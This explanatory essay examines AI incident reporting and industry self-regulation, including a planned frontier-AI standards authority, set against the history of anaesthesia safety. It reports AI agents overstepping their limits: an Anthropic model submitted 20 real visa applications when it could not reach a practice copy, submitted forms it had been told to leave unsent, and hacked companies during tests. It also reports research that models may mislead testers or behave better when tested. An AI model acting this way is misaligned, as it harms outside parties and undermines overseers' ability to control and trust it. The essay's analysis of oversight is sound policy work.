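Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. This happened once in May and 19 times in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). All 20 submissions were incomplete applications for temporary visas. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised, so the reviewer would record no injury or payment.

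The quality of care is harder to judge. A claims reviewer asked what a careful anesthetist would have done. In this case the model made the error, but someone decided to give it a live internet connection, and someone could have read the record of what it did in May. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times Claude submitted the form anyway because it expected another confirmation page. Cooper, who blamed many anesthetists' errors partly on badly designed machines, would probably have asked about the form's layout as well as the model.

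Anthropic could easily have prevented the incident. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests, a step that would have stopped all 20 applications. If someone had noticed the May application, Anthropic could have stopped the other 19. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that anyone had noticed it by August.

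Hoefer thinks the case looks like a control incident under the federal definition, since the model left the practice environment and entered a live government process. A company could dispute this by arguing that 20 unfinished forms were not "significant."

The reviewer would soon run out of information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the affected organizations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders do not know exactly what the model's instructions were, when someone first noticed the applications, or how many times the model did the task without trouble. The Closed Claims reviewers skipped files that had too little information to reconstruct the events, and the public record of this case, unlike the full one Anthropic holds, is nearly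 that thin.

### Forms, files and counts

Anesthesiologists could compare a death in Seattle with one in Boston because the reviewers asked the same questions about both. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard template for reporting AI incidents and proposed one. NIST, NSA and CISA advise each organization to set its own severity criteria, and they list a common severity score as future work.

Several public databases are meant to fill the gap. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and includes alleged harms and near harms. It hosts several competing systems for classifying its cases, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws cases from reputable news media and includes only harm that has happened. Because these databases depend largely on what newspapers and companies choose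 to publish, they resemble Pierce's folder of clippings more than the Closed Claims Project.

The databases also differ in what they count as one incident. By October 2026 the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, which covers only agents, had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, but OpenAI's image uploads alone numbered 53. Someone has to decide whether to count those uploads as one incident or 53, and the visa applications as one or 20. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. Anesthesiologists rarely faced this problem because each claim had one patient.

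An agent's transcript preserves its actions in order, which makes it a better record than anything a claims reviewer had. Caplan's group could not explain 196 cases of inadequate ventilation because nobody had written down what happened. But transcripts are harder to get than insurance claims. The Closed Claims Project got its files from 35 insurers, which had their own reasons to want fewer accidents and could share the files without identifying any doctor. No outside party holds the transcripts of several AI developers, and there are so few leading developers that removing a company's name from a report would do little to hide its identity.

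METR's access comes from agreements that the companies chose to sign. Congress has had less success getting answers. In August, the House members asked Anthropic whether anyone there, or at Irregular, a company involved in the tests, had seen unusual activity before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. They asked again in a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office, which said Anthropic's reply had not answered the question.

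Even with full access, no person could read 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic had Claude read the suspicious ones. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that developers train some models in ways that give the models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific method for reducing the problem. If that is right, an investigator should not rely on a model to review the conduct of another model from the same developer. The claims reviewers had a milder version of this problem, since they were anesthesiologists judging other anesthesiologists.

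Developers could count total use, which the Closed Claims Project could never do for anesthesia. The UK institute's exercise had such a count, which gives a rate of nine runs in 43, or 21 percent. With so few runs, the true rate for that exercise could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 35 percent. It also can't be applied to ordinary use, because the exercise tested one model on one hacking task, with its cyber safeguards off and its internet access on. Anthropic's count of four break-ins among 481 million transcripts doesn't give a useful rate either, because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. A useful figure would be the number of control incidents per thousand tasks in which the agent could reach outside systems, but no developer appears to publish one.

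Developers also see only some of what their models do. Matias and Zhang point out that when a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it cannot observe what the model does afterward. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang want the duty to report to cover the companies that deploy agents as well as the ones that train the models.

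### Publishing what went wrong

NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face announcement. One presentation, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguished information sharing from incident reporting. It described information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments to learn from one another, and incident reporting as a formal notice to an official body. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended and that their list of unfinished work included information sharing and evidence collection.

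The foundation shared information through its newsletter. Most of the new AI rules instead concern incident reporting, and a report can be filed with a government office without anyone learning from it. The EU does not require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

The companies have partly made up for this by publishing reports on their own websites, and at least once a disclosure has prompted others. After OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own agents had hacked companies during tests. Similarly, Duke's 1990 abstract on carbon monoxide prompted two other hospitals to get in touch about their own cases. But a developer that publishes on its own website decides which cases to include and how to describe them. A newsletter editor outside the company could at least ask for missing details, although the foundation's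 editors once cut the name of a drug from a report.

### Proposals for outside reviewers

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the AI governance think tank published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company.
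3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbors, which protect those who report from some legal consequences.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the whole industry hears the lessons.

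Most of the disclosed cases from 2026 happened during testing or internal use, so extending the rules to those settings matters most for that year's cases. Tracing matters because Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in but did not name the intruder for five days. Hospitals never needed a tracing rule, because an injured patient could find out who gave the anesthetic.

The third recommendation raises the question of who would investigate. In early September, after the Hugging Face breach, a group of experts called for a new federal investigative agency, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026). They argued, among other things, that luck had limited the harms so far and that "luck is no substitute for the law." In Britain, a parliamentary committee on human rights has proposed a single AI oversight body with statutory powers, though its concerns were broader, including deepfakes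 and the misuse of biometric data.

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that members of both parties in Congress had proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents, after a series of technology outages. They also proposed safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use. The Department of Homeland Security set up a similar body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022. It examined several major hacks, including a theft of government emails from Microsoft's servers. It had no power to compel companies to hand over records, and the department dismissed its members in January 2025.

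Both weaknesses matter for AI. A board without the power to demand transcripts would depend on developers' goodwill, as METR does now and as the foundation's traveling team would have depended on the goodwill of hospitals. A board whose members an administration can dismiss may also hesitate to criticize companies that the administration favors. An agency with legal powers like those of the NTSB, which investigates airliner crashes, would avoid the first problem, but Congress would have to create it. In the meantime, a voluntary body could do what the Closed Claims Project did if developers agreed on a form and let outsiders fill it in.

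### Candid reports and lawsuits

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. The state has set up an office, called DIGIT, that both monitors incidents and enforces the law, so an engineer who reports to it is writing to a possible opponent in court. American hospitals also feared that their reports would be used against them, until the 2005 law on patient safety organizations kept most of those reports out of lawsuits. No equivalent law covers AI.

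One objection to a safe harbor is that developers do not seem to need it. They published dozens of cases in 2026 without any protection. They also face less risk under the main federal hacking law than an ordinary intruder does, because it requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorization, and nobody at the company intended the agent to break in. But the cases they volunteered mostly did little damage. A company might be less open about an incident that killed someone, and Cruise was not open with regulators about the pedestrian its robotaxi had dragged.

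State prosecutors have a stronger objection. Mawson reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September while investigating what its models had done, and said that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable." A broad safe harbor would let a company keep an embarrassing fact out of court by reporting it. It could also weaken the kind of pressure that made anesthesiologists act. They organized partly because their malpractice costs were so high, and the Closed Claims Project had files to study only because patients had sued.

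Medicine and aviation have dealt with this through limited protections. The 2005 law shields a hospital's report on an accident but not the patient's chart. After an airliner crash, lawyers may use the facts that NTSB investigators gathered, but not the board's conclusion about the cause. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can escape a penalty, unless the violation was a crime or led to an accident. An AI version could protect a developer's analysis of an incident while leaving the transcripts available to the courts. It could also reduce penalties for early reports, but not for a company that waited until a journalist asked about the incident.

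This division between records and confidential analysis would protect AI developers more than it protects hospitals. A chart covers one patient, and the family's lawyer can read it in an afternoon. Someone suing an AI developer might have to find one transcript among hundreds of millions, and the analysis that identifies it would be confidential.

People harmed by an agent may also not know that they have anything to sue over. A family knows that a patient had surgery, but the Philadelphia police found an AI's message to them only after Anthropic told them about it. A safe harbor for AI agents would therefore need to protect developers only if they notify the affected people by a fixed deadline, a condition that the medical law could do without.

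## The standards body planned by frontier AI developers

Congress has not decided who should investigate AI incidents, but the largest developers have begun planning a body to write standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, named for the most capable models of their time, by early 2027. The three companies have more money than the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) had in 1986 and far fewer people to persuade. But anesthesiologists who ignored the ASA's standards risked losing in court and paying more for insurance, and it isn't clear what a developer would risk by ignoring the new body's standards.

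### How the plan took shape

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body on July 14, 2026. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later become a condition of offering a model in the United States. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as expecting most of the money to come from industry, because testing would need top technical staff and a lot of computing power.

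The White House considered a similar plan and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. The most detailed public account of what happened next is *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. By this account, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed the plan, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also mentions reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against an industry body.

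On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already started talking. OpenAI confirmed the talks on September 15. Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they would go ahead without government oversight.

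According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not settled whether the authority should also run tests itself. Some members wanted it to add to the testing done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small federal office that evaluates advanced models. That office has since become a less certain partner. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

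The people under discussion for chief executive, chair and other posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI; Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser; Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state; and David Friedberg, an investor. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the federal testing office. The group had not yet approached some of them.

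The working group did not expect to evaluate Meta or many developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in the first round. The standards could apply to them later if their models passed a capability threshold set by the authority. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch, a leader or a list of members.

### Where FINRA's power comes from

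FINRA is a private, nonprofit self-regulatory organization, a body through which an industry makes and enforces rules for its own members. It oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which fund it through fees. It examines the firms' books and can order a firm to hand over records or a broker to testify. A hearing panel can fine, suspend or expel an offender. The offender can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market, and finally to a federal court.

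Firms obey FINRA because federal law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join it, and a firm that FINRA expels can no longer do business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it can change them and overturn FINRA's punishments.

In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations under the SEC's supervision, and they registered the National Association of Securities Dealers the next year. Membership was voluntary, but staying out was expensive because Congress let members deny outsiders the price discounts that dealers gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983. The association merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

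Hassabis's plan would also start as voluntary and become compulsory. But Congress gave the brokers' association SEC oversight and a commercial advantage for its members from the start, while the planned authority has neither. As of late September, the companies had not set out the authority's enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

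Congress could not give a private authority FINRA's powers without government oversight. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. The judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot use government power without government supervision. To shut a developer out of the market, the AI authority will need a federal agency to check its decisions.

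### Three designs for a safety body

If a developer released a model without the outside tests that its competitors run, a charity like the foundation could publish an article about the risk or pay a researcher to study it, but it could not make the developer do anything. A professional society like the ASA could have a written standard that calls for the tests, but nothing would happen to the developer until the model hurt someone and the victim's lawyer could show the standard to a jury. A body like FINRA could demand the developer's records and take the model off the market before anyone was hurt.

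The authority's planners modeled it on FINRA, but without a law behind it, it would work more like the ASA, writing standards and depending on others to enforce them. The ASA had some advantages. Its members voted on the monitoring standards through their delegates, and the standards applied to individual doctors, each of whom had a license and usually an insurer. The authority's standards would apply to a handful of companies, which would write the standards themselves. In that respect, the authority would be closer to the Anesthesia Safety Consortium, the industry-funded group whose list of monitors the ASA did not adopt in 1986.

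Frontier AI developers already have something like the foundation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum publishes papers on safety practices, and in March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. Its AI Safety Fund, which pays outside researchers, started with more than $10 million from the four founding companies and several philanthropists. By comparison, the anesthesia foundation took about 35 years to give away $13.5 million. But the forum's members are all developers, whereas most of the foundation's first directors worked in hospitals and universities. The foundation has also publicized a donor's contaminated drug, and the forum has no similar record.

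Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls what appears to be the same document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), give staff the power to stop models from hacking, accept outside evaluation, and have a board committee review reports on these controls. The government announced no way to enforce these promises, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding." In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono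 (2026) considers the agreement a step toward self-regulation and positive in many ways, though he thinks it leaves questions open.

The Joint Commitment resembles Arizona's 1985 monitoring guidelines more than any of the three bodies, because it gives advice that the signatories have accepted and can interpret for themselves. It may still help the authority. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, notes that the document encourages the companies to meet regularly and set standards. He expects Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, to let them form a self-regulatory organization. Clayton oversaw FINRA as chair of the SEC.

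| Body | What it does | Who controls it | Who pays | What a company or doctor risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The foundation | Educates and funds research | A mixed board, mostly anesthesiologists at first | The ASA, equipment makers and other donors | Nothing directly |
| ASA | Writes standards for its specialty | Delegates of its members | Mainly its members | Losing a lawsuit; higher insurance premiums |
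| FINRA | Writes rules, inspects firms and punishes offenders | A board with more public than industry members, under the SEC | Brokerage firms | Fines, suspension or the end of its business |
| Planned authority | Would write standards and accredit auditors | Undecided; three developers are planning it | Probably developers | Undecided |
| Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund | Publishes practices, shares information and funds research | Member companies | Member companies, with philanthropists contributing to the fund | Nothing directly |
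| Joint Commitment | Records promises by six companies | No separate body | Each company pays its own costs | Embarrassment |

### What would make developers comply

The authority could expel a member that broke its rules. Expulsion would embarrass a company that had advertised its membership, but the company could go on selling its models. Members could also leave, or vote to weaken a standard that had become inconvenient. Developers have already revised their own safety policies. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but asked it to reverse changes it had made in the third version.

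State law could give the authority's standards more force than its members do. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it incorporates industry-consensus best practices. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer wrote the authority's testing standard into its framework, California could penalize it for skipping the tests. However, the law does not require developers to adopt any particular standard, and a developer could avoid this risk by keeping its framework vague.

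The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which imposes safety duties on the companies that offer the most advanced models in Europe. *AI Act Documents* explains that a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties. A company may decline to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but the duties still apply, and the EU can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaching them. The authority's standards could work in the same way if European regulators accepted them as evidence of compliance, though regulators might hesitate to accept standards written only by American companies.

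Customers could also put pressure on developers. Many large businesses won't buy online software until the seller shows them an outside auditor's report on its security. They could likewise ask AI developers for a certificate from an auditor accredited by the authority. But a customer mostly cares about its own data and staff. In the incidents of 2026, those affected were usually not customers of the developer, as with the Philadelphia police and the Australian government.

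### Courts

A written standard could help someone sue a developer, as the ASA's standards helped injured patients. The first large test may be a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed in San Francisco. Duball reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against computer intrusion and argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company. Since January 2026, another California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own.

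If the authority had required developers to cut off internet access during dangerous tests, the plaintiffs could point to that rule. Without such a rule, OpenAI might reply that it had followed every rule that existed, which would help its defense but not settle the case. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges that sank in a storm, partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had them at the time, but the court decided that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

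The prospect of lawsuits could also make the standards worse. The ASA's committee welcomed the legal consequences, but its standards applied to doctors who mostly met them already. Three companies facing large claims have a reason to write standards that they already meet and that would be hard for a lawyer to use against them. Anthropic warned investors in its 2026 stock offering that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims," and its lawyers will presumably read any draft standard with those claims in mind.

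### Insurers

Anesthesiologists adopted monitors partly because insurers gave discounts to those who used them. AI developers would feel similar pressure only if they needed insurance and insurers wanted to sell it, but many insurers have been trying to avoid AI.

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that three large insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. WR Berkley's proposed wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, issued optional clauses that have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. An insurer that refuses to cover AI has no reason to offer a developer a discount for good conduct.

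Anesthesia accidents were easier to insure than AI failures because they happened one at a time. One anesthetist's mistake did not make others more likely to make the same mistake, so an insurer could cover thousands of doctors and predict roughly how many claims they would have. A faulty update to an AI model could injure thousands of customers on the same day. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that led to as many as 10,000 losses at once. Insurers also had years of anesthesia claims to study, and they have nothing comparable for AI agents.

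The largest developers may be able to do without insurance. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was too high. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Individual anesthesiologists did not have that option, and a 20 percent discount on insurance was worth changing their habits for, but a company that can raise billions of dollars would hardly notice such a discount.

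Insurance has made more progress with the businesses that use AI. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. For example, it might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. The same year another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, began combining insurance for AI agents with its own safety standard and audits. This combination is the closest anyone in AI has come to the Massachusetts discount, but it has more influence over companies that deploy agents than over the developers that train the models. Deployers might pass the pressure on by asking developers to share their losses.

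### Whether a standard could measure anything

Most of the ASA's requirements were easy to verify, and the pulse oximeter was the best example. It continuously gives one number, and anesthetists know roughly how low that number can go before the patient is in danger and can act on it at once.

Even blood oxygen is hard to measure reliably. The oximeter at Duke read 99 to 100 percent while carbon monoxide was poisoning the patient. In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan found that oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen in Black patients nearly three times as often as in white patients. Doctors could find these errors by comparing the readings with a laboratory test of the patient's blood, but AI developers have no equivalent test for how dangerous a model is.

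Some AI safety rules would still be easy to check. An inspector could see whether a test computer is connected to the internet, whether the developer kept its transcripts, and how many hours it took to report an incident. Like the ASA's requirement that an anesthetist stay in the room, these rules concern what people do rather than the condition of the model. Turning off internet access would have prevented the 20 visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted, so such simple rules can be worth having.

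A regulator can easily estimate how much computing went into training a model from the developer's records. California's law applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵. But these figures are only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

A rule about the model's behavior would be much harder to verify. If the authority allowed an agent to exceed its limits in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a violation to be 95 percent confident that the model met the standard. For a rate below one in a million, the tester would need about three million. The result would apply only to the kinds of task in the test and to that version of the model, and the developer might release a new version the next month. A model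 may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use.

Tests of dangerous abilities have similar problems. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis, co-written by two former senior federal AI officials, concludes that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models. It notes that models reach the top score on many tests, which then no longer distinguish between them, and that testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Testers can also miss an ability if they don't prompt the model skillfully enough.

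The Future of Life Institute found that developers' own frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decisions. International standards don't fill these gaps, according to *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, which describes them as often abstract, not designed for frontier AI, and too slow to keep up with it. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute offered to work with developers on practices that could later become formal standards, and said it did not want to mandate requirements.

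The authority could start, as Harvard's committee did, with rules that no reasonable member of the field would dispute, such as those on internet access, records and reporting deadlines. But Hassabis proposed the authority mainly to determine whether models are safe to release, and those rules would not be enough to determine that.

### Control by the regulated companies

The most obvious danger is that the companies will write rules that suit themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations analysis compares a developer-funded testing body with bond-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies selling the bonds. Before the 2008 financial crisis, those agencies gave high grades to mortgage investments that later collapsed. Competition can also push a company to take less care with safety. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's staff had raised concerns about the security of its models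 months before the Hugging Face breach, and that its executives had wanted faster testing.

FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. This helps but does not guarantee good supervision. In 2009 a committee of the board found that FINRA's examiners had missed chances to uncover the fraud of Allen Stanford, who had sold investors billions of dollars in bogus certificates of deposit.

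Defenders of the plan can answer that few people outside the companies know how to test frontier models, and that nobody can test them without the companies' cooperation. Government control also has dangers, as the White House's hold over the federal testing office shows. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

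These are good reasons for the companies to supply money and expertise, but not for them to have the deciding vote. Under a Council on Foreign Relations proposal, neutral donors would pay for the people who define what "safe" means, and the companies would pay for shared testing equipment. The anesthesia foundation took money from equipment makers but gave them only a minority of board seats, and its support for their monitors still raised doubts. A body whose only founders are three of the companies it would regulate has a much larger conflict of interest.

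### Competition law

Rival companies that agree on how to make or sell their products risk breaking the antitrust laws, which forbid agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Safety standards are usually legal, but companies have abused them. In the 1970s, an official at the dominant maker of a boiler safety device also helped run the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped arrange a letter from the committee suggesting that a rival's product was unsafe, and his company's salesmen used it to drive away the rival's customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing.

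FINRA has some protection from antitrust law because a federal agency supervises it. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the antitrust laws did not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had put them under the SEC's authority. An AI authority without government oversight could not rely on that argument. A 2004 law reduces the damages that standards organizations can face, but three companies meeting on their own would not qualify, because the law requires organizations to notify the government and follow an open process that balances different interests and allows appeals.

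OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and pointed to similar cooperation among airlines, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have nonetheless proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take American companies' data. Lehane is probably right about agreements to share incident reports or test methods. His position would be weaker if the companies agreed to delay releases or slow development, as Amodei's essay might lead them to, because antitrust law is strictest about agreements to offer customers less.

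Similarly, the Justice Department sued the ASA in the 1970s over a guide that members used in setting their fees, and lost in 1979. The ASA's monitoring standards do not appear to have led to any such case, probably because every anesthesiologist could meet them, so they shut no one out of the market.

### Developers left outside

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. At least 12 companies had published safety frameworks by November 2025, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), so the three developers planning the body are a small part of the field.

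Open-weight developers have the most to lose. The three companies sell access to models that run on computers they control or license, so they can watch for misuse. If they required every developer to monitor how people use its models, developers who publish weights couldn't comply. The rule might be sensible, because a developer can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. But it would also remove competitors who give their models away.

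The planners could reply that a capability threshold spares small developers the cost of testing until their models become dangerous. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why companies below the threshold should have no say in where it lies. In the October Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen recommends a second class of members that would include banks and health care companies that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These members could object publicly when the authority rejected their advice, or appeal to a government overseer. The anesthesia foundation's first board included a nurse anesthetist and competing equipment makers.

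### Delaying legislation

A voluntary body may also give legislators an excuse to do nothing. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. In the report that 李 summarizes, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organization, without solving the problem. Three years after the forum began, three of its four founders are planning another body to do what it could not.

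The companies can answer that they asked for federal oversight first and turned to a private body only after the White House plan stalled. OpenAI also says it supports bipartisan legislation on catastrophic risks. In September, Claims Journal wrote that any such bill had little chance of passing in 2026, so a private authority launched that winter would not have displaced a law that was about to pass.

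Some doctors accepted Harvard's anesthesia rules partly to keep outsiders from imposing worse ones, and most states never passed a monitoring law. New Jersey's anesthesiologists, however, asked the state to enforce their standards and got a stricter regulation than they had planned. The AI companies' request for federal oversight suggests they might follow New Jersey's example, but that would mean asking Congress to let someone else make their rules stricter.
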